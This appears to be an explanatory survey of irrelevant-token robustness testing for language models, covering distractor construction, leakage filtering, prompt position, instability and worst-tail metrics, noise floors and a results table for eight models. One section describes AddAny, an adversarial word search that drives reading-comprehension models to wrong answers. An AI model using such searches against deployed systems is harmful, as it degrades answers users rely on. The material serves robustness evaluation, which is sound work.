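# Testing whether language models ignore random and irrelevant tokens in a prompt

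## What the test asks of a model

An irrelevant-token test measures whether a language model keeps its answer when someone adds text unrelated to the question. In the simplest case, the added text is a single word. A model should complete "The capital of Germany is" with "Berlin". It should also complete "Calculator. The capital of Germany is" with "Berlin", and with the same confidence, because the word "Calculator" carries no information about German cities.

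*The Intrusion Pathway* (Kukreja, Gupta and colleagues, 2026) uses this pair in its running example. The model's score for "Berlin" fell by 0.2 when "Calculator." came first, and rose by 4.8 when the added text was "Germany's capital city is Berlin." Whether a fall of 0.2 counts as a failure depends on how a model turns scores into answers and on what it means to keep an answer.

### From prompt to answer

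Language models work on tokens, which are words or pieces of words. The tokens a user supplies form the prompt. The model uses the prompt to compute the probability that each token in its vocabulary comes next. A sampling procedure picks one token and appends it to the text, and the model repeats the computation on the longer text until the answer is complete.

The probabilities start out as logits, one real-valued score per token. A function called the softmax exponentiates each logit and divides by the total, so that the results add up to 1:

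p(t) = exp(u_t / τ) / Σ_s exp(u_s / τ)

Here u_t is the logit of token t, the sum runs over the whole vocabulary, and τ is the temperature, normally 1. *Speech and Language Processing* (Jurafsky and Martin, 2026) gives an example with a vocabulary of four tokens that might follow "So long and thanks for". Logits of 1.2, 0.9, 0.1 and −0.5 for "all", "the", "your" and "that" give probabilities of 0.44, 0.33, 0.15 and 0.08. Lowering the temperature to 0.5 raises the probability of "all" to 0.59, and lowering it to 0.1 raises it to 0.95. At a temperature of 10, the four tokens are almost equally likely. As the temperature approaches zero, sampling becomes greedy decoding, which always takes the most likely token and so gives the same output each time for the same prompt.

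Token probabilities depend only on the differences between logits. Adding the same amount to every logit changes no probability, so a lower logit for "Berlin" does not by itself make "Berlin" less likely. If the other logits stay the same, a fall of 0.2 multiplies the odds of "Berlin" by exp(−0.2), or about 0.82, which takes a probability of 90% to 88%. A rise of 4.8 multiplies the odds by about 120. The probability of the gold token (the token that begins or forms the correct answer) can also fall when another token's logit rises, even if its own logit stays the same. Kukreja and colleagues therefore record the change in both the gold token's logit and its log-probability.

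Nearly all current language models are transformers. A transformer keeps a vector, a list of numbers, for each token and updates it layer by layer. Attention heads bring in information from other positions, which is how an unrelated word can affect the output. A feedforward network (or MLP) then processes each position separately. The attention heads and the feedforward network both add their output to the existing vector, which researchers call the residual stream. The model computes the logits for the next token from the final vector at the last position.

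An attention head, as Jurafsky and Martin (2025), in an earlier draft of *Speech and Language Processing*, describe it, derives three vectors from each token: a query, a key and a value. To update token i, the head compares the query of i with the key of every token j up to and including i, turns the scores into weights with a softmax, and adds up the values in those proportions:

α_ij = softmax over j of (q_i · k_j / √d_k), output_i = Σ_j α_ij v_j

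where d_k is the length of the query and key vectors. A further matrix then brings the output to the size of the residual stream. Each layer has several heads with their own matrices (eight in the original transformer), so that different heads can pick up different relations between tokens.

In each attention head, the softmax weights at a given position add up to 1, and none is ever exactly zero. If an irrelevant word such as "Calculator" comes before the user's query, every head gives it some weight at every later position, which leaves less for the other tokens. The standard design has no way to mark a token as safe to ignore, so training has to produce attention queries, keys and values that keep the extra contribution from changing the answer.

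### Irrelevance and invariance

Let x be the task, y the answer and d the added text, the distractor. The distractor is irrelevant when

p(y | x, d) = p(y | x) for every possible y,

where p stands for the correct probabilities, those that a careful reader should assign given the information. Statisticians call this conditional independence: once x is known, d adds nothing about y.

When a question has a settled answer, the definition is useful only for a reader who is not yet certain of it. Someone who knows that Berlin is the capital of Germany assigns that answer a probability of 1 whatever comes first, so both "The capital of Germany is Munich" and "The capital of Germany is Berlin" would satisfy the equality. For an uncertain reader, both sentences are evidence, although the first is misleading.

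Researchers had a similar difficulty defining which features of a dataset a learning program can discard. Turney's *The Identification of Context-Sensitive Features* takes up a solution that John and colleagues proposed in 1994. A feature is strongly relevant if it improves the prediction even when all the other features are known. It is weakly relevant if it is redundant when all the others are known but helps when some are missing. It is irrelevant only if it is neither. By this definition, "Germany's capital city is Berlin" is redundant but not irrelevant for a reader who knows some geography.

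In ordinary usage the word is looser. Niu, Yuan and colleagues (2025), in *Llama See, Llama Do*, object that studies of distraction tend to call any text irrelevant if it lacks the information needed for the answer. For a question about which continent Greece is on, that covers "Messi is a football player", "Japan is in Asia", the false "Greece is in Asia" and a grammatical sentence with no meaning, although these may affect a model very differently. The values that Kukreja and colleagues give for their running example show how wide the spread can be:

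| Text placed before "The capital of Germany is" | Change in the logit of "Berlin" |
|---|---|
| Germany's capital city is Berlin. | +4.8 |
| The capital of France is Paris. | +1.8 |
| Calculator. | −0.2 |
| Computers are useful. | −1.1 |
| Computers perform mathematical simulations efficiently. | −2.3 |
| The capital of Germany is Munich. | −2.6 |

The sentence about France helps even though it mentions no German city, because it shows what sort of word should come next. Niu and colleagues found the same with "In Argentina, people speak the language of", which the model Llama-3.1-8B tended to complete with "love" or "football". When a sentence about Russian in Russia came first, "Spanish" became the top completion. Such text is evidence about which question is meant, so conditional independence fails and the text is not a distractor in the sense used here. The two sentences about computers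 are distractors, and the longer one lowered "Berlin" almost as much as the false statement did. These values are for a single query, and another query could put the rows in a different order.

Irrelevance is a fact about the task. Invariance is the matching property of the model. Writing q for the probabilities that the model itself assigns, a model is invariant to d when

q(y | x, d) = q(y | x) for every possible y.

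A model that answers "Munich" with the same probability in both cases meets this condition, and so does a program that ignores its input. Invariance therefore doesn't guarantee accuracy, but a tester can check for it without knowing the right answer.

Bayesian accounts of rational belief also require that evidence unrelated to a hypothesis leave belief in it unchanged. *From Evidence to Belief* (2025) tests language models against this requirement. The experiment first paired questions with off-target evidence from the same dataset, then with evidence from a dataset on a different subject. Science and trivia questions were paired with arithmetic problems, and arithmetic problems with trivia. With evidence from the different subject, the models' confidence, accuracy and calibration moved closer to their levels without any evidence, but did not fully return to them.

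### Three meanings of "unchanged"

A claim that a model ignores irrelevant text may mean that its average accuracy does not change, that it gives the same answer to each question, or that its output probabilities are unchanged. Unchanged probabilities imply the other two, apart from random variation in sampling, but the accuracy or the answers can stay the same even when the probabilities change.

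A distractor can change a model's accuracy on individual questions without changing its average accuracy. For example, if accuracy falls from 90% to 60% on one question and rises from 40% to 70% on another, the average stays at 65%. In *The Illusion of Robustness*, Zhang, Koyejo and Yang (2026) found this kind of cancellation when they placed long runs of pseudo-words, random strings of letters that look like words, before questions from MMLU-Pro, a difficult multiple-choice benchmark. The average accuracy of OpenAI's gpt-4.1 changed by 0.0 percentage points, but its accuracy on individual questions moved up or down by an average of 4.3 points, after correcting for variation from random sampling.

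A stable average may be all that matters for ranking models on a benchmark. Zhang and colleagues are more concerned with models that act in several steps. For these models, the behaviour on each question matters, because one changed answer can trigger an irreversible action or affect later decisions.

Checking whether the answer stays the same is straightforward under greedy decoding. At a temperature of 1, even two runs of the same prompt can give different answers, so the tester has to repeat each question many times and compare how often each answer appears. Scoring answers only as right or wrong also misses some changes, since a model that switches from one wrong answer to another keeps the same score.

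The strictest test requires the probabilities to stay equal when random or irrelevant tokens are added. In the four-token example above, lowering the logit of "all" by 0.2 cuts its probability from 0.44 to 0.39, but greedy decoding still picks it. Lowering the logit by 0.4 makes greedy decoding pick "the" instead. Changes too small to alter the output seem to be very common. Niu and colleagues put a single random word, such as "Promotion", before questions like "What color are mangoes on the inside? They are". This raised the logit of the random word in all five models they tested. Tokens that are out of place in an answer typically have probabilities between 0.00001 and 0.001, and their appearance in the context could multiply these by 10 to 100. A token that rises from 0.00001 to 0.001 will still hardly ever become the answer. All five models therefore failed the strictest test, but mostly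 in ways a user would never see. A usable test needs to allow some tolerance or measure how far the probabilities are from equal.

### Origins in software testing

The test in its present form goes back to *Beyond Accuracy* (Ribeiro, Wu and colleagues, 2020), which introduced CheckList, a method for testing language software by its behaviour alone. The idea comes from metamorphic testing in software engineering, where the tester checks a relation between two outputs instead of comparing one output with a known correct result. In a CheckList invariance test, the tester alters the input in a way that should not affect the label and expects the same prediction, so the text doesn't need to be labelled. Ribeiro and colleagues set a tolerance of the kind just described by counting a failure only if the prediction changed and its probability moved by more than 0.1.

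One of their tests already added random strings, in the form of web links and user handles such as "@pi9QDK", to tweets about airlines. They ran the tweets through five systems that classify sentiment as positive, negative or neutral. Amazon's commercial system failed on 24.8% of the tweets, Google's on 13.4% and Microsoft's on 9.6%, while the research models BERT and RoBERTa failed on 11.4% and 7.4%. All five failed more often than in a companion test that swapped two neighbouring letters to imitate a typing error. In a separate reading comprehension test, an irrelevant sentence in the passage led to failures in 9.8% of cases.

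These systems either classified text or extracted answers from a passage. *Large Language Models Can Be Easily Distracted by Irrelevant Context* (Shi, Chen and colleagues, 2023) extended this question to prompted language models by inserting one irrelevant sentence into school arithmetic problems. Much of the later work also uses meaningful but irrelevant sentences. Niu and colleagues included random words as one of several conditions, and Zhang and colleagues focused mainly on meaningless text.

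### Why random tokens, and what they leave out

Random tokens are the cleanest distractors because nobody has to judge whether they are irrelevant. A person who picks a sentence "about something else" may overlook a link to the question or a hint about the expected form of the answer, as with the sentence about France. If a program draws tokens without access to the question or the answer, the tokens are independent of both, so p(y | x, d) = p(y | x) by construction. The equality also holds when x is replaced by any part of it, so the distractor meets the stricter definition of John and colleagues. The tester can also generate as much of this text as the experiment needs.

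Words drawn at random from a real vocabulary can still carry accidental meaning. If the draw includes "Berlin", a model that isn't told how the text was generated could treat the word as a hint. Pseudo-words remove most of this risk. Zhang and colleagues call them the cleanest way to isolate the effect, and add that they are "not intended to be fully naturalistic".

In practice, the text around a task looks quite different from random tokens. A coding agent, a model that edits software by itself, reads source files, execution logs and the output of other tools before it changes a few lines. A research agent collects web pages, many of which turn out to be useless. Such material is fluent and often shares a topic or format with the task. Some passages are hard negatives, which resemble useful evidence but do not support the answer. A random-token test does not measure whether a model can distinguish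 hard negatives from useful evidence. Random tokens are also unusual text, and it may be reasonable for a good predictor to respond to an unusual prompt.

The harm from random tokens is not a reliable lower bound on the harm from ordinary irrelevant text. The Germany example suggests that it could be, since "Calculator." did less damage than either sentence about computers, and so does the milder effect of remote evidence in *From Evidence to Belief*. But Zhang and colleagues compared pseudo-words with web pages, random real tokens and earlier question-and-answer turns, and found no fixed order. On the worst-affected questions, pseudo-words did the most harm on MMLU-Pro and the least on SimpleQA, a set of short factual questions.

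## How distractors are made and where they are placed

To build an irrelevant-token test, researchers have to choose a kind of token, generate the text without looking at the question, remove accidental overlap with the answer, and insert the result at a fixed place in the prompt. Each choice can change the outcome, so to repeat the test, other researchers need to know all of them, including the separator between the distractor and the question.

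### Five recipes

| Recipe | Sample | Main drawback |
|---|---|---|
| One word from a corpus | Promotion | The result depends heavily on the word |
| Draws from a tokenizer's vocabulary | kitchenette Findings Bolsonaro remember | Real names and code fragments turn up |
| Pseudo-words | nwz grfogdm qzdk cfkywa | Looks like nothing a user would send |
| A repeated symbol or whitespace | thousands of spaces in a row | Very unusual input, with no variety |
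| Unrelated sentences | Springs compress under load. | Someone has to check that they are unrelated |

The smallest distractor is a single word. Niu and colleagues drew theirs from the Brown corpus, a collection of about a million words of American English, and put one space between the word and the question. Sampling from running text picks common words far more often than sampling from a list of distinct words, so testers should report which method they used.

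For longer distractors, a program can draw tokens uniformly at random from the vocabulary of a tokenizer, the software that splits text into tokens. Zhang and colleagues used the vocabulary of gpt-oss-120b, an open-weight OpenAI model. The resulting text mixes several languages, word fragments, programming terms and proper names. The tester should leave out the control tokens that mark the start and end of messages. The tester should also recount the tokens after joining them, because the tokenizer may split the joined text differently.

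The pseudo-word recipe comes from research on training data. Mohri, Duchi and Hashimoto (2026), in *A Bitter Lesson for Data Filtering*, wanted documents with no useful content, to see how much junk a model could tolerate during training. They built 10,000 random strings and joined random draws from them with spaces. Zhang and colleagues added a filter against real words and used the text in prompts:

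1. Generate random strings of 3 to 8 lowercase letters.
2. Discard any string whose frequency in English is above 1.5 on the Zipf scale, the base-10 logarithm of a word's occurrences per billion words. The cut-off is about 32 occurrences per billion.
3. Keep 10,000 strings as a fixed vocabulary.
4. Draw strings uniformly from this vocabulary and join them with spaces until the text is 10,000 tokens long.
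5. Make ten such contexts and put each of them before every question.

The ten contexts averaged about 21,130 characters, with 2.1 characters per token. If all six string lengths are equally common, each context contains about 3,250 pseudo-words of about three tokens each.

Step 2 matters mostly for short strings. There are only 17,576 three-letter strings, and "sun" and "cat" are among them. The chance that an unfiltered vocabulary contains a particular six-letter word such as "berlin" is about 1 in 185,000. Word lists also differ in what they include. *Prosodic Structure as a Critical Component in Phonemic Language Modelling* (2026) notes that the frequency database wordfreq includes web artefacts such as "https", while a standard English word list lacks inflected forms. The more inclusive wordfreq is safer for screening pseudo-words, since "https" appears many times in language models'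 training data. The paper also rejected pseudo-words that sounded like real ones. In one category this removed 3,244 candidates, more than the 2,000 pairs it kept. A spelling filter would let such strings through, and a model might well recognise some of them as misspellings.

Distractors made of repeated symbols or whitespace cannot contain an answer word. *Silent Tokens, Loud Effects* (2025) used the padding token, a placeholder that software adds to make several prompts equally long. A mask normally hides this token from attention, but the experiment put 0 to 128 padding tokens before the prompt and left them visible, to imitate a common programming error. *Context Length Alone Hurts LLM Performance Despite Perfect Retrieval* (Du, Tian and colleagues, 2025) gives an example with 25,000 space tokens between the facts of an algebra problem and its question. Reproducing this setup requires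 counting tokens rather than characters, because many tokenizers merge a run of spaces into one token.

Unrelated sentences are the distractors closest to what a deployed model receives. Kukreja and colleagues wrote a pool of sentences of 8 to 18 words about mechanics, biology, agriculture, everyday objects, weather and abstract concepts. For longer distractors, they took paragraphs of about 100 tokens from WikiText-103, a collection of Wikipedia articles. Niu and colleagues drew facts from a database, using only those whose subject and answer were both of a different type from the question's. For example, "The capital of Canada is Ottawa" could precede a question about the colour of mangoes.

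### How information leaks in

Tokens drawn at random, without regard to the question, can still include the answer by chance. If the vocabulary has 200,000 tokens and each distractor has 10,000, a given token appears in about 5% of distractors, and the chance that it appears in at least one of ten distractors is 39%. On a multiple-choice test with ten options, the chance that a single distractor contains at least one of the ten answer letters as a token is also 39%.

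Such overlap matters because models raise the logit of any token already in the prompt, as they did with "Promotion". Niu and colleagues call this contextual entrainment, and showed that the single word "Asia" could distract Llama-3.1-8B when it had to name Greece's continent. The same tendency would have helped if the word had been "Europe". Even pseudo-words carry some of this risk, because the tokenizer splits them into short pieces and an answer may begin with one of them.

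Kukreja and colleagues filter their Wikipedia paragraphs separately for each question. They reject a paragraph if it contains the correct answer or the subject of the question, or any other valid answer or subject for the same relation. They also reject it if it contains a word close in meaning to the answer. To measure closeness they use GloVe, a table that assigns each word a vector based on the words it tends to occur with, and compute the cosine similarity

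cos(a, b) = a · b / (|a| |b|)

between the two words' vectors. The cut-off is 0.5. For "The capital of Germany is", the filter removes paragraphs that mention Berlin or Germany, but also those that mention Paris or France.

Removing the other capitals also keeps the right answer's absence from being a clue. If the filter removed only "Berlin", the remaining text could mention every capital except that one.

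The filter can reject unrelated distractors and miss related ones. A plain substring search for "Oman" also matches "woman", and a description such as "the city divided by a wall until 1989" could pass because GloVe compares single words.

In arithmetic tasks, numbers in the distractor text need separate treatment because a model could use any of them in its calculation. *Exploring LLM Reasoning Through Controlled Prompt Variations* (Chatziveroglou, Yun and Kelleher, 2025) added Wikipedia pages, news articles and financial statements to school mathematics problems. Checking that a financial statement doesn't contain the final answer would not be enough to make it neutral. It's simpler to use text without digits.

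Instructions are the easiest leak to overlook because they often come from the tester's own template. Chatziveroglou and colleagues introduced their irrelevant documents with the line "Below is some context you may find useful to answering the question above". The line is false and invites the model to use the documents. OpenAI's gpt-4o gave 62.5% fewer correct answers in this condition. The documents also filled up to 90% of the space available for the prompt, so the drop could come from their length, their figures, their irrelevance or the invitation to use them. In another condition, the researchers appended sentences such as "Add the name of a color before every adjective." An instruction like this is not a distractor, because it changes what counts as a correct response.

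### Before or after the question

In causal attention, a token attends only to itself and earlier tokens, so its vector does not depend on later tokens.

If the distractor comes first, every token of the question can attend to it, so an unrelated sentence can change the vector for a word in the question, such as "Germany", before the model starts to answer. If the distractor comes after the question, the question's vectors are the same in every layer as they would be without it. In either order, the model can attend to both texts when it produces the answer. A distractor at the end can therefore still draw attention away from the question and add its own content, and it also puts more distance between the question and the answer.

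Ok and Lee (2026), in *Lost in the Prompt Order*, measured how much this restriction matters, using helpful passages instead of distractors. They gave 21 models reading-comprehension questions with four options. Average accuracy was 69.3% with the passage first and 54.5% with the passage after the question and options, which was about the same as with no passage. Encoder models such as BERT, in which tokens can also attend to later ones, showed almost no gap. Two interventions support the explanation. When Ok and Lee blocked the options from attending to a passage placed first, accuracy fell to 42.5%. When they repeated the options after a passage placed last, accuracy rose to 62.8%.

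The same restriction seems to give the model little protection from a distractor at the end of the prompt, even though a distractor there cannot change the vectors of the question or the options. Kukreja and colleagues moved their distractors from the start of the query to the end, and also to the middle, between the subject and the relation. In both positions, the correct answer's logit fell by an amount within the confidence interval for distractors at the start. At least for short factual and name-matching prompts, a distractor can do its usual damage without changing the question's vectors.

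A distractor at the end of the prompt needs a cue after it, such as "Answer:". Otherwise the most likely next token may continue the distractor.

Du and colleagues put filler in the middle of the prompt, after the facts and before the question, to imitate a long conversation in which the user returns to an earlier point. The filler can then affect the question's vectors but not those of the facts. Jia and Liang (2017), in *Adversarial Examples for Evaluating Reading Comprehension Systems*, avoided the middle of a paragraph because an inserted sentence can separate a pronoun from the noun it refers to. This may change the passage's meaning, in which case a changed answer would not be a failure.

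### Message boundaries and token counts

Chat models receive a prompt as a series of messages, and the software marks where each one begins and who sent it. Zhang and colleagues put the distractor in a separate user message, between the system message, which holds general instructions, and the message with the question. Niu and colleagues put only a space between the distractor and the question. A message boundary could help a model treat the distractor as separate from the question, so results from one layout may not apply to the other. With no separator, the tokenizer might merge the last letters of the distractor with the first word of the question, which would change the question.

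The same number of tokens can also correspond to different amounts of text, because models use different tokenizers. Zhang and colleagues measured their 10,000 tokens with the gpt-oss-120b tokenizer and sent the same text to every model they reached through a company's interface, so some of these models may have received more or fewer than 10,000 tokens. For models they ran on their own computers, they cut the text to 1,000 tokens with each model's own tokenizer, so the models received the same number of tokens but not necessarily the same text. Either method is defensible if the tester reports which one they used.

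The answer's length in tokens also varies between models. In *Length Is Cheap, Competition Is Not* (Liu, 2026), models have to find a four-digit code in a long text. The code takes five tokens in the Qwen and SmolLM2 models and three in OLMo and Llama. Liu adds up log-probabilities over these tokens and therefore compares losses only within a model. Testers should also measure the length they achieved, since it can differ from the target. *Same Task, More Tokens* (2024) reports both. In one task, a target of 3,000 tokens gave an average of 2,991, and a target of 250 gave 238. In another task, the 250-token target gave 305.

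### Random or selected for harm

Let s(x, d) be the probability that the model answers question x correctly with distractor d, and s(x) the probability without it. A tester who draws distractors at random estimates the average effect,

mean over d of s(x, d) − s(x),

while a tester who searches for the most harmful one estimates the worst case,

minimum over d in S of s(x, d) − s(x),

where S is the set of candidates. More random draws make the average more precise without shifting it in either direction. A larger S can only lower the minimum, so a worst-case result means little unless the tester says how large the search was.

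Jia and Liang's AddAny, an early example of such a search, attacks models that answer a question by selecting words from a paragraph. It appends ten words to the paragraph, with no regard for grammar. The search starts with ten random words from the 1,000 most frequent in the Brown corpus and goes through their positions in random order. At each position it tries 20 random common words and every word of the question, and keeps the one that gives the lowest expected F1 score, a measure of word overlap with the correct answer. It makes up to six passes, adds four new starting sequences after the third, and stops as soon as the model's top answer shares no word with the correct one. The search can take thousands of queries per question.

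AddAny lowered the average F1 score of four models from 75.7% to 6.7%. AddCommon, a variant that could not use words from the question, lowered it to 46.1%. Much of AddAny's strength therefore came from overlap with the question, and AddCommon is the better match for a distractor without task information. But AddCommon still chooses words by their effect on the correct answer, so unlike words drawn blindly, its words depend on that answer. Someone has to check by hand that the added words don't contradict it. For AddAny, Jia and Liang read 100 cases in which the model had failed and found no contradictions.

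The harmful sequences were also fairly specific to the model they were found for. Those that AddAny found for the single version of Match-LSTM reduced its score to 7.6%, but the other three models still scored between 54.1% and 60.9% on them, down from their normal 75.4% to 80.0%. Jia and Liang did not test ten unselected words, so their results can't show how much of the other models' loss any ten words would have caused.

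Selecting the worst result also exaggerates harm when the measurements are noisy. If a reader makes a careless mistake on 5% of questions, the chance of at least one mistake in five attempts is 23%, even with no distraction. Jia and Liang saw this when they gave the questions to crowdworkers, people hired online for small tasks. Accuracy fell by 13.1 points when they counted the worst result from up to five distracting sentences, but by only 3.4 points with one sentence chosen at random.

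Some studies of model internals also select distractors for the damage they do. Kukreja and colleagues used the most damaging sentence for each query by default, then repeated the analysis with random sentences, sentences that did median damage and one fixed sentence. The pattern inside the model stayed the same, but the size of the damage depended on the selection. Their default figures therefore overestimate the damage an arbitrary sentence would do.

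### Checklist of controls

- Use the same questions with and without distractors. Chatziveroglou and colleagues drew 56 new problems for each experiment, so some of the differences between their conditions may come from the problems.
- Make several distractors and save the vocabulary, the random seed and the final text. Liu regenerated every prompt from its seed and could then count how many added statements conflicted with the correct one.
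- Search the final text for answers, answer letters, related words, digits and instructions, and report how many candidates the filter rejected.
- Keep the instructions, message layout and answer cue identical in all conditions.
- Compare at least two recipes at the same length and position. Liu used random numbers, random words and one repeated sentence.
- Try the distractor both before and after the question.
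- Report characters as well as tokens under each model's own tokenizer, and make sure that the software has not cut off part of the prompt.
- Before blaming length, include ordinary visible text as a control, since whitespace and masked tokens can have effects of their own.
- If the distractors were selected for harm, state the number of candidates and the criterion, measure the chosen ones again with fresh samples, and add unselected distractors from the same pool.

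## How the effect is scored, and what current models score

With the distractors fixed, the tester collects two sets of answers to the same questions, one with distractors and one without. Since sampled answers vary from run to run, accuracy on a single question is a proportion. Let s_i0 be the accuracy on question i without a distractor and s_ic the accuracy with one. The change on that question is

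Δ_i = s_ic − s_i0

The main scores differ in how they combine these changes over N questions.

### Mean change, instability and the worst tail

The mean accuracy change is the average that benchmark reports normally give:

mean change = (1/N) Σ_i Δ_i

Gains and losses cancel in this sum. Instability (INS), which Zhang and colleagues report next to the mean, drops the signs before averaging:

INS = (1/N) Σ_i |Δ_i|

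Worst-tail degradation (WTD) covers only the questions that lost the most. The tester ranks the questions from the largest loss to the largest gain and keeps the first K%, which is m = KN/100 questions, rounded up. If T is this set, then

WTD = −(1/m) Σ_{i in T} Δ_i

The minus sign turns an average loss into a positive number.

Suppose a test has 100 questions. With distractors, 5 questions go from always right to always wrong, 5 go from always wrong to always right, and 90 stay the same. The mean change is 0. INS is 10%, because 10 of the 100 questions changed completely. At K = 10, the worst tenth consists of the 5 questions that went from right to wrong and 5 that did not change, so WTD is 50%. It would be 100% at K = 5 and 25% at K = 20, so a WTD figure is hard to interpret without its K.

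Such cancellation also occurs with other additions to a prompt. In *When Tools Get in the Way*, Paturi, Kenzhebayev and colleagues (2026) gave six models simple questions together with a related but unnecessary tool, such as a weather lookup for a question about the atmosphere. They then added an earlier, successful use of the tool to the conversation. Gemini 2.5 Pro's accuracy fell only from 65.6% to 63.2%, but of the 499 questions it had answered correctly without any tool, 86 changed from right to wrong at this step and 74 changed back from wrong to right. A related tool is not a distractor in the sense used here. The experiment asked each question only once per condition, so an unknown share of the 160 changes is sampling variation.

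### Other ways to count changes

INS does not record which answer the model moved to. *When Irrelevant Text Matters* (2026) tested models that answer questions about images by adding text unrelated to the image. It reports the flip rate, which reflects how many individual predictions change, and the share of "yes" answers. Accuracy generally fell, and in most settings the models also answered "yes" less often, a shift that INS would not show.

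Romanou, Ibrahim and colleagues (2026), in *Brittlebench*, start from variance instead. They write Y = 1 for a correct answer and Y = 0 for a wrong one, ask each question under many versions of the prompt, and split the total variance of Y into two parts:

Var(Y) = variance between questions + average variance within a question

Variance between questions comes from differences in difficulty, and variance within a question comes from changes to the prompt. The brittleness score is the within-question share of the total variance.

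This share depends strongly on how many questions the model gets right. Suppose that in the example above, 60 of the 90 unchanged questions are always right and 30 are always wrong. Accuracy is 65% in both conditions, and the total variance is 0.65 × 0.35 = 0.2275. Each of the 10 changing questions has a variance of 0.25, which contributes 0.025 to the average over all 100 questions, so brittleness is 0.025 / 0.2275, or 11%. If all 90 unchanged questions are always right, accuracy is 95%, the total variance is 0.0475, and brittleness is 53%. INS is 10% in both cases. Romanou and colleagues found that changes to the prompt accounted for more than half of the variance on the benchmarks MMLU and GPQA. They attribute this to saturation, meaning that many models have reached similar levels on these tasks. The example shows one way saturation raises the brittleness score.

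For models that act in several steps, *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (2026) measures how consistent a system is when it repeats the same task under the same conditions. The consistency score is (2p − 1)² averaged over tasks, where p is the success rate on a task. A task scores 1 if the system always succeeds or always fails, and 0 if it succeeds half the time. This score can't replace a comparison between conditions, because a model that is always right without a distractor and always wrong with one has perfect consistency in both conditions and an INS of 100%.

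### The noise floor

INS is positive even when the distractors have no effect. Two samples of answers to the same question rarely contain the same number of correct ones, and because INS is calculated without the sign of each difference, these chance differences cannot cancel out.

The size of this noise floor follows from the sample size. Suppose that the model's true accuracy on a question is s in both conditions, and that the tester draws n independent answers in each. Each measured accuracy then has a variance of s(1 − s)/n. The difference between the two has twice that variance, so its standard deviation is √(2s(1 − s)/n). For a roughly bell-shaped distribution around zero, the average absolute value is √(2/π), or about 0.80, times the standard deviation. Hence

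expected |Δ_i| ≈ 2 √( s(1 − s) / (πn) )

If a model gets a question right half the time and answers it 20 times in each condition, chance alone gives the difference in measured accuracy a standard deviation of 15.8 percentage points. The expected absolute change is about 12.6 points (12.5 by exact binomial calculation). It falls to about 7.6 points at a true accuracy of 90% and to zero at 100%. Halving the change expected from chance takes four times as many answers.

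WTD has a higher floor because it averages only the worst results. If every question in a test had a true accuracy of 50% and the distractors had no effect, the average loss in the worst tenth would still be about 28 points. Jia and Liang's crowdworkers showed the same selection effect when only the worst of several attempts counted.

Zhang and colleagues estimate the floor with a bootstrap, which uses the recorded data to construct 1,000 artificial experiments in which the distractors have no effect. They calculate INS and WTD in these experiments and subtract the resulting floor from the observed scores. For gpt-4.1 on MMLU-Pro, subtracting the floor of 2.2 from the observed INS of 6.5 leaves 4.3, and subtracting the floor of 11.0 from the observed WTD of 30.7 leaves 19.7. Across the eight models they tested, the INS floor on MMLU-Pro ranged from 1.6 to 3.3 points. This is well below 12.6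 because, for most questions, a model is either right on nearly every attempt or wrong on nearly every attempt.

As a check on WTD, they also divided the answers to each question into random halves, separately for each condition:

1. Calculate the change on every question from one half of the answers.
2. Select the questions with the largest losses in that half.
3. Measure the loss on these questions in the other half.
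4. Swap the halves, repeat the procedure, and average the two results.
5. Do the same for 200 random splits and average again.

Bad luck that puts a question in the tail in one half does not make bad luck in the other half more likely, so the measurement is unbiased for the selected questions.

The split-sample WTD was higher than the bootstrap-corrected WTD for all eight models on both MMLU-Pro and GPQA. For Mistral-Large-3 on GPQA, the two values were 61.7 and 53.2. The bootstrap correction probably subtracts too much. It removes the whole noise floor, but noise adds little to the average size of large real changes because it enlarges them about as often as it shrinks them. The split-sample value is also somewhat low, because noise in the half used to select questions lets some less affected ones into the tail. Both methods are therefore more likely to understate the damage than to exaggerate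 it.

Greedy decoding does not remove the noise floor either, because servers process many requests together and the rounding in their arithmetic depends on which requests share a batch. A tiny difference in a logit can change one token, and the rest of the answer may then change too. Rane (2026), in *Exact on Paper*, measured this at temperature zero with a four-billion-parameter Qwen3 model on 3,380 tasks from five benchmarks. Restarting the same software changed 24.6% of the generated texts and flipped 1.4% of the graded outcomes between right and wrong. Sending the same requests in a different order raised these figures to 29.0% and 1.7%. When Rane switched to routines whose rounding does not depend on the batch, all repeated runs matched token for token, and generation was about 4% slower. A distractor test needs this kind of control because thousands of extra tokens per prompt can change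 how a server groups and divides its work.

One repeat is also too few to estimate the floor. In Rane's experiment, pairs of restarts differed on 25 to 62 tasks. When the pair with the fewest differences served as the floor, the test rejected a third run in which nothing had changed. Rane recommends at least three repeats, preferably including some with the requests in a different order.

*Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals* (2025) distinguishes prediction noise, the variation when a model answers the same question again, from data noise, which comes from the choice of questions. Sampling more answers per question reduces only prediction noise. Asking the same questions in both conditions can reduce data noise, because differences in difficulty between questions then largely cancel out. To account for the data noise that remains, Zhang and colleagues redraw the set of questions 1,000 times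 with replacement, keeping all answers to each question together, and calculate a 95% confidence interval from the results.

### Eight models on four benchmarks

*The Illusion of Robustness* (Zhang et al., July 2026) uses questions from four benchmarks. It draws 500 at random from each of MMLU-Pro, SimpleQA Verified (a revised version of SimpleQA), and the text-only part of Humanity's Last Exam (HLE), a collection of very hard expert questions. It also uses 190 of the 198 graduate-level science questions in GPQA-Diamond, after a keyword filter removed eight that might have triggered the companies' abuse policies.

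Each model gave 20 answers per question without a distractor and 20 with the 10,000-token pseudo-word contexts described in the previous section, for a total of 67,600 answers. The default prompt asked for an answer with a brief explanation. A language model then graded the final option or fact given in each response and ignored any that were mentioned earlier and dropped.

| Model | MMLU-Pro INS | MMLU-Pro WTD | GPQA INS | GPQA WTD | HLE WTD (split) | SimpleQA WTD (split) |
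|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| gpt-5.5 | 2.4 | 10.0 | 4.9 | 12.1 | 5.3 | 14.1 |
| gpt-5.4 | 4.6 | 26.2 | 6.2 | 21.7 | 22.4 | 10.7 |
| gpt-4.1 | 4.3 | 19.7 | 5.6 | 22.7 | 5.2 | 15.5 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 4.8 | 15.9 | 3.0 | 7.7 | 5.0 | 32.1 |
| Grok-4.20-NR | 5.4 | 21.4 | 6.6 | 22.6 | 17.7 | 25.4 |
| Mistral-Large-3 | 8.4 | 47.3 | 11.3 | 53.2 | 13.8 | 58.0 |
| gpt-oss-120b | 3.7 | 15.3 | 1.3 | 8.5 | 3.8 | 11.2 |
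| gemini-3.1-fl | 5.9 | 17.6 | 13.6 | 21.6 | 12.5 | 38.4 |

All values are in percentage points. The MMLU-Pro and GPQA columns show observed scores minus the noise floor, and the HLE and SimpleQA columns show the split-sample WTD, which tends to be a few points higher.

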